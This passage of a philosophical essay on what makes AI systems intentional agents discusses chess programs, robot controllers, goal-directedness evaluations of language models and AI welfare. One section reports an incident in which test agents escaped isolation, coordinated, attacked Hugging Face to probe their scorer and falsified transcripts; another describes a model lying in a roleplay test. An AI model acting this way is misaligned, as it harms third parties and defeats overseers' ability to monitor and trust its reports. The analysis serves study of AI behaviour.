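Shea concludes that a realist account of agency should also require mechanisms that keep a system's goals and actions reasonably consistent. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. The guest has to give the two goals fairly stable weights, or each action will undermine the last. A system with more elaborate ways of pursuing goals has more room for conflict, and so needs these mechanisms more. Shea treats the requirement as a matter of degree, because people are often quite incoherent.

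The requirement is a useful addition to the four-part account, which applies to one choice at a time. It also suggests an answer to Abel and colleagues' question about boundaries, though Shea doesn't present it as one. If two parts of the robot share a mechanism that settles conflicts between 100 and 40 centimetres, that is a reason to treat them as one agent, but if they share no such mechanism, they are more accurately described as two agents in one casing. By the same reasoning, the stick in the dark room is outside the person, because it doesn't help settle what the person will do.

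### Evidence from inside the system

Suppose three machines all push with a strength of 6 on the smooth floor and 8 on the rougher one. One looks up its pushes in a list, one is the machine that pushes with $c + 5$, and one predicts results and has a stored target of 100 centimetres. The description "It wants the box at 100 centimetres" fits all three equally well, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour on these two floors.

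An experimenter who opens the machines can look for a part that determines where the box ends up. In the predicting machine, replacing the stored 100 with 40 changes the pushes to 3 and 5, and the box stops at 40 on both floors. In the machine that adds 5, replacing the 5 with a 2 has the same effect, so that machine also contains something like a goal, in units of force. The list contains no single number that determines where the box stops on both floors.

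If the experimenter then changes the predicting machine's prediction for a push of 6 on the smooth floor to a false value of 60, the machine stops choosing 6 there. The machine that adds 5 has no such prediction to change. This difference between the machines doesn't depend on how an observer describes them.

The evidence from living brains is harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that cells in the brains of mice tracked the animals' *progress* towards a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice need not represent the goal explicitly. But the finding doesn't settle whether they do, because progress has to be towards something, and another part of the brain may specify the goal.

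Evidence of this kind could also bear on the dispute about Ella. Dennett allows that a detailed look inside her just before she orders would favour Brown or Jones, but he doesn't think it would refute the other, because both men had agreed to ignore such details to make prediction easier. That is a good reason not to blame Jones as a forecaster, but it doesn't make the details irrelevant to what Ella wanted. Dennett's view is more plausible if the details match neither theory. For example, if nothing in Ella favoured either dish until the waiter asked, she had no earlier preference for either man to get right.

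Evidence about a system's internals matters most when the system enters a new situation. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, by jbkjr (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the intentional stance may have predicted a system well so far without giving any reason to expect that it will keep doing so. He thinks that reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the system's mechanism or trends in earlier results. jbkjr agrees, but still thinks that when people call something an agent, they mean that it is predictable from the intentional stance. The two positions are compatible. The list machine and the machine that predicts behave alike on the two familiar floors. On a third floor, the list has no entry, but the predicting machine can choose a push as soon as it has measured the friction.

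### How far goals depend on the description

Some of the observer's choices only determine which question the observer is asking. The observer can ask about the person or the person with the stick, or about the mouse's interest in this cheese or in any cheese, and the answers can differ but all be true. Other choices can be corrected because they make the description worse. An observer who leaves out the cheese, or says that a rock wants to persuade someone, predicts and explains what happens less well.

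Dennett's deeper indeterminacy remains possible, but we have to check for it in each system. It requires two descriptions that predict about equally well and no inner evidence that favours either. The three machines don't meet this condition, because opening them shows how each one chooses. People may meet it for some of their wants. If Oscar has never considered whether 111 centimetres would do, and nothing in him settles how he would react, his goal region has no exact upper edge. An observer can write down 110 or 111, whichever is convenient, but can't choose between 100 and 40 that way, because Oscar will drag the box back if it stops at 40.

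## Judging artificial agents

Software companies call many of their products "agents", and textbooks use the word almost as freely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a standard definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. To find out whether an artificial system is an *intentional* agent, an observer has to take the same steps as with Oscar. The results differ considerably between a chess program, a robot controller and a language model.

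### A chess program

A chess program acts on the position on the board. Its goal region contains every position in which the opponent's king is checkmated. The program has the rules, so it can work out exactly what each of its moves does. Like friction, the opponent's reply affects the result, but the opponent chooses it to do as much damage as possible.

Traditional programs, such as the free program Stockfish, choose by searching. Let $p$ be the position, $a$ a move, $b$ a reply and $v$ a score for the position that results. A program that looks one move and one reply ahead picks

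$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_b v(f(p, a, b))$$

Suppose one move leads to a score of 5 or −2, depending on the opponent's reply, and another always leads to 1. The program picks the second. Real programs search much further ahead, and when they can't reach the end of the game, they estimate $v$ from the last position reached. The goal is in the rule that gives checkmate the highest score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program uses the same search to select moves that lead to losing, with no further practice, so it passes the devaluation test.

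The steps of the search also distinguish means from side effects. Suppose the program sacrifices its queen because the opposing king must capture it, moving to a square where checkmate follows. The program relies on the capture, so it intends the capture. If it also leaves a pawn undefended on the other side of the board, because the game will end before the opponent can take it, losing the pawn would not be part of the plan.

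Programs that don't search are harder to judge. In "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on evaluations of millions of positions by the chess engine Stockfish. One version learned to copy Stockfish's moves. Another learned to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and picked the move with the highest estimate, which is almost exactly the choice rule in the four-part account. This second version chooses by a predicted result, even though it doesn't have to work out the positions between the move and the end of the game.

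A network that only outputs a move might still predict internally, and its activity can provide evidence that distinguishes prediction from a list of moves. In "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network", Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. In positions they had selected for requiring foresight, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity at the square of that later move also made the network worse at choosing its current move.

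### A learned robot controller

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to slide Oscar's box, the patient, to 100 centimetres. The goal was in the reward function during training, but the engineers can delete that function afterwards and the arm will push as before. If they later want the box at 60 centimetres, the arm will still push it to 100, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. An arm that takes the target as an input will adjust, though it may use an inverse rule that maps the target directly to a push.

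Many successful controllers resemble the machine that measures the friction $c$ and pushes with $c + 5$. "RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" (Kumar et al., 2021) describes a four-legged walking robot with two networks. One uses the robot's recent movements to estimate conditions such as its load and the ground friction, and the other turns this estimate into commands for the joints. The robot can walk on sand and carry heavy loads, but its design doesn't require it to predict where its body will be after a step.

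Other robots do learn to predict. "DayDreamer" (Wu et al., 2022) reports that a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. It learned a world model and trained its policy on the model's predictions. When the robot walks, however, the policy goes directly from the present state to a movement, without trying out alternatives first. On a strict reading of the four-part account, the walking robot alone therefore doesn't qualify as intentional, but the robot together with its learning process does. A controller that runs its world model before every movement qualifies on its own.

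The observer can distinguish these designs by giving the robot a new target and watching its first push. A planner can aim at the new target at once, while a robot like DayDreamer's has to practise on its model again. The design also determines whether we can separate the effects a robot intends from those it only foresees. If the planner's model includes a cup in the arm's path, the planner may foresee knocking it over. A controller that makes no predictions can't foresee this, so the broken cup is evidence only about its training.

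### A language model with tools

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by using some of that text to operate tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. The patient depends on the task. If a user asks for a flight on Friday for under 400 dollars, the patient is the set of bookings in the user's name, and the goal region contains those with such a flight. If the user asks for a written argument, the patient may be the reader's mind.

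An artificial agent's goals can come from several sources at once. The user gives it one in a request, the developer may give it another in instructions, and training leaves lasting tendencies, such as answering briefly.

| | Chess program with search | Learned robot controller | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The position on the board | The box, or the robot's own body | Files, bookings, a reader's beliefs |
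| Where the goal is | The rule for scoring positions | The training reward, and sometimes a target input | The prompt, and tendencies from training |
| Evidence of prediction | The search itself | A world model that runs before each movement | Written reasoning, and activity in the network |
| Useful test | Reverse the scores | Change the target and watch the first push | Change the outcome and count the results of many runs |

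Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A model might write that one fare is cheaper but not refundable, and then choose the other. The choice appears to be based on a prediction, though the model may have reached it independently of the written reasoning. An experimenter could test this by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the choice changes.

### Separating effort from ability

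If a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities towards a given goal. Let $R_\pi$ be the agent's score on a task, $R_0$ the score from acting at random and $R_c$ the best score that something with the agent's capabilities could get. Then

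$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

An agent that uses its capabilities fully scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%. With three blocks to choose from, random pairs average 15 centimetres and the best pairs average 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.1 but averages only 15.8. Its score is $0.8/1.1 = 0.73$. The last 0.15 centimetres don't lower the score, because they are beyond the model's ability.

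To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. They asked a model to measure one block as accurately as it could, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well every time. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random, or to do all of this without being given the heights beforehand. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

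Most models did not use their full capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 11.32 centimetres for one of them, although no block was taller than 10. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

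The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse.

The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A low score can also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be balancing accuracy against speed. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could handle a stone that can't move towards some cheese. But the stone's best possible score equals its random score, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

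For the four-part account, the score is evidence about whether a system uses its abilities to pursue a stated goal, but it doesn't show how the system chooses. The machine that pushes with $c + 5$ would score 1. All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the results of their actions.

An agent also has to keep its goal for as long as the task lasts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in their hardest test. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

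### A model in a maze, from outside and inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues made the most complete attempt so far to combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside a language model. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model received a whole grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from fully open to maze-like.

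The model took an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This is good evidence against a simple preference for, say, moving right.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps took it towards the key. Keys usually help in games, so the sight of one may have prompted the movement, much as the sight of food drew Hershberger's chicks. When there were two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It then reached the goal 71% of the time, against 75% without the key, but with only about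 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

To look for a map inside the network, the researchers trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two steps from the true squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The model therefore has rough information about where it is and where it has to go.

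A step that is wrong on the real grid could be right on the map in the model's activity. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken steps were optimal on the map the probe recovered. This is suggestive, but two of the four possible directions are often equally good, so some of these matches would occur by chance. The real grid also accounted for the model's steps better than the recovered map did, with about 87% of steps optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the probe loses information when it has to name a single square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the recovered maps fitted more of the steps, though extra candidates also make it easier for any step to fit.

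Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason, and 66.5% just after the model had finished. Before reasoning, it got the first five steps all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each direction at random. Random guessing is a weak comparison, however, because routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that could tell only the general direction of the goal would beat it.

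For the four-part account, it matters whether the model uses this information. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's steps changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is close to showing it another grid, so this doesn't establish that the map guides the steps. The evidence supports the claim that the model represents the patient and is somewhat sensitive to the goal, but it doesn't show whether the model chooses each step because of where it predicts the step will lead.

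### Roles and words

Outside a maze, the observer also has to find out what the goal is. Bennett points out that behaviour reveals a goal only to someone who knows the agent's beliefs, and this is a particular problem with artificial agents. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt.

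Prompts can make an artificial agent's intentions harder to judge because they can create a character. In one test prompt, the model is a secret service agent in a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe after a breach that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and assured him that they were safe. The test counts this reply as dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a novel, so the model may have been writing a character who lies rather than lying itself.

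An observer can sometimes check whether a goal belongs to the model or to a role by ending the role. When the researchers told Gemini to stop roleplaying and describe itself after prompts like this one, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. When a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get it to say anything else. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The researchers conclude that the plain statement may have changed what the model believed about itself, while the White House story gave it a part to play. A goal that disappears when the roleplay ends probably belonged to the part. A goal that remains could belong to the model, but the model could also be staying in character to keep up a lie.

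Observers also can judge a chatbot's beliefs by little besides its words. If Oscar says that the box is empty and then braces himself to push it, the bracing shows that he really thinks it is full. If a chatbot says that the box is empty and later says that it is full, observers have only two statements and no reason to treat either as its true belief. Tools partly restore the difference between words and actions, because deleting a file or paying for a flight changes something whether or not the model meant what it said. But a model might treat the tools as part of a test, with no real effects.

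Shea requires an agent's goals to fit together. This is difficult for such a system across conversations, since the same network can argue for a motion in one and against it in another. It may be easier within a single long task, as the results on goal drift suggest. This is a reason to judge the model together with its instructions and its record of the task so far, and to expect the verdict to vary with the combination.

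### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

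Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents could already produce the right answers. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in any other way. More answers would therefore not have helped them, but information about the scorer might have.

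This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, in which the observer guarantees a result and asks whether the agent still has a reason to act. Here events had already guaranteed the answers, and the agents attacked anyway. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were also wrong about the scorer, which made no such check. The attack makes sense only given what the agents predicted, so an observer who knew only how the scoring worked would have found it pointless.

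Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments meant to gain information for the others. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one wrote "We should obey collective", delayed, and then seems to have been persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail. Its goal may have been the success of the group. But some of the agents that took such risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer too early, so they had little to lose by failing. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need to compare agents that still expected to pass with agents that did not.

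The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

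Credulity is a particular problem when judging an agent's motives, because it means accepting the reasons the agent gives. The conclusion about the scorer has some other support. The agents had the answers and carried on, and some warned newcomers not to look at the answers, which would have been strange unless they expected the scorer to punish looking. This behaviour is stronger evidence than anything a single agent wrote about itself.

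### Whose goals they are

People often object that the goals of software belong to whoever runs it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, agrees for calculators but thinks this is wrong for AI agents. He points out that hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of attacking Hugging Face, and that no human had given it to them. This is a good answer to the claim that every goal comes directly from an operator, but the agents pursued that goal to pass a test that people had set.

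A deeper objection starts from living things. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argued in "Defining Agency" (2009) that an agent must act according to norms that arise from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar keeps itself in existence by doing so, so success and failure matter to it. Nothing happens to a chess program when it loses, and losing is bad only by a standard that people set. Barandiaran and Almendros applied this view to language models in "Transforming Agency" (2024) and concluded that they aren't autonomous agents, because their activity doesn't produce or maintain them and they don't generate their own goals.

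The difference the argument relies on is real, but it bears on a different question from the one the four-part account addresses. The bacterium meets the argument's condition without predicting anything. Oscar's wish to have his table against the wall is his own even though it does nothing to keep him alive. A defender can reply that Oscar's wishes are his because his existence depends on what he does. But then a program that had to earn the money to pay for its own computers, and stopped running when it failed, would go some way towards having goals of its own, even if it chose its actions exactly as before.

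We also can't settle whether an agent is intentional by showing that somebody else supplied its goal. Parents may bring up a child to run the family shop, and the grown child can still run it as her own. Christian List makes a similar point about organisations in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021). For List, an intentional agent has states that work as beliefs and desires, and the capacity to act on them. A company can meet these conditions even though people founded it for their own purposes, and he argues that an AI system can too. His argument depends on a functional definition of agency, which Barandiaran does not accept.

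Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that systems trained only by supervision are not, because only the former are sensitive to the *instrumental* value of what they do. A supervised system learns to give the right output for each input, while a system trained by reinforcement also learns from what its outputs lead to. On this view, the chess network that copied Stockfish's moves is not an agent, but one that learned by playing and winning could be. Language models usually begin by learning to predict existing text, a form of supervised learning, and many then receive reinforcement for completing tasks. By Butlin's criterion, only this second stage could make them agents.

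The criterion explains how a system could acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it, but it depends on the system's history. Suppose a developer trains one network by reinforcement, then trains a second by supervision to copy it until the two are identical. The criterion would count the first as an agent but not the second. That may be a reasonable way to decide where a goal came from, but the four-part account must classify the two networks alike, because they now choose every action in the same way. Butlin has also argued that reinforcement learners that use a model to search ahead can act for reasons. That claim is much closer to the four-part account because it concerns how a system chooses.

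### Moral standing

Some philosophers think that agency is enough to make an AI system a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues present this argument in "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), alongside a more familiar one based on consciousness. The argument from agency has two premises. The first is that "robust agency" is sufficient for moral standing. The second is that certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choice are sufficient for robust agency, and that AI systems may soon have them. Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that both premises are true, and that companies should therefore start to assess their systems and prepare.

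They distinguish levels of agency that might matter. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also form attitudes towards its own attitudes, and a rational agent can ask whether its attitudes are justified. The higher levels resemble the detached self-awareness that Brinck and Gärdenfors require for full intentionality. Oscar reaches these levels when he wonders whether he should care so much about where his table stands.

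The main reply is that only a capacity for feeling counts, because frustrating a system's goals can't make things worse for it if nothing feels good or bad to it. Butlin, one of Long's co-authors, defines sentience in "Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience" as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and says that it is arguably sufficient for moral standing and may be necessary. Others deny that sentience is necessary. In "AI Wellbeing", Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires, and that on leading theories of welfare their lives can go better or worse even if they feel nothing.

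The chess program is a problem for the first premise. It counts as an intentional agent within its game under the four-part account, yet hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by switching it off when it is about to win. Someone who bases moral standing on agency must therefore require more than this account does, such as reflection, goals that stay coherent over time, or a life that extends beyond one game. This raises the question of why any of those additions should matter morally if simple goal pursuit doesn't.

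Whether an agent intended a harm affects how its developers should respond. If it deleted a user's files as a means to its goal, they should expect it to look for another way to delete them when they block the first. If the deletion was a side effect, protecting the files may be enough, as long as the agent can still reach its goal. In either case, the people who built and deployed the agent remain responsible.

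Judging an artificial agent to be intentional would show, at most, that it represents some results as ones to bring about. It would not establish that the agent feels anything. Butlin starts from the similar idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as to be obtained or avoided, but treats consciousness as a further question. A system judged not to be intentional might still have moral standing, because a creature can suffer without choosing actions by their predicted results. A newborn baby, for example, can be in pain long before it can predict what a push will do.
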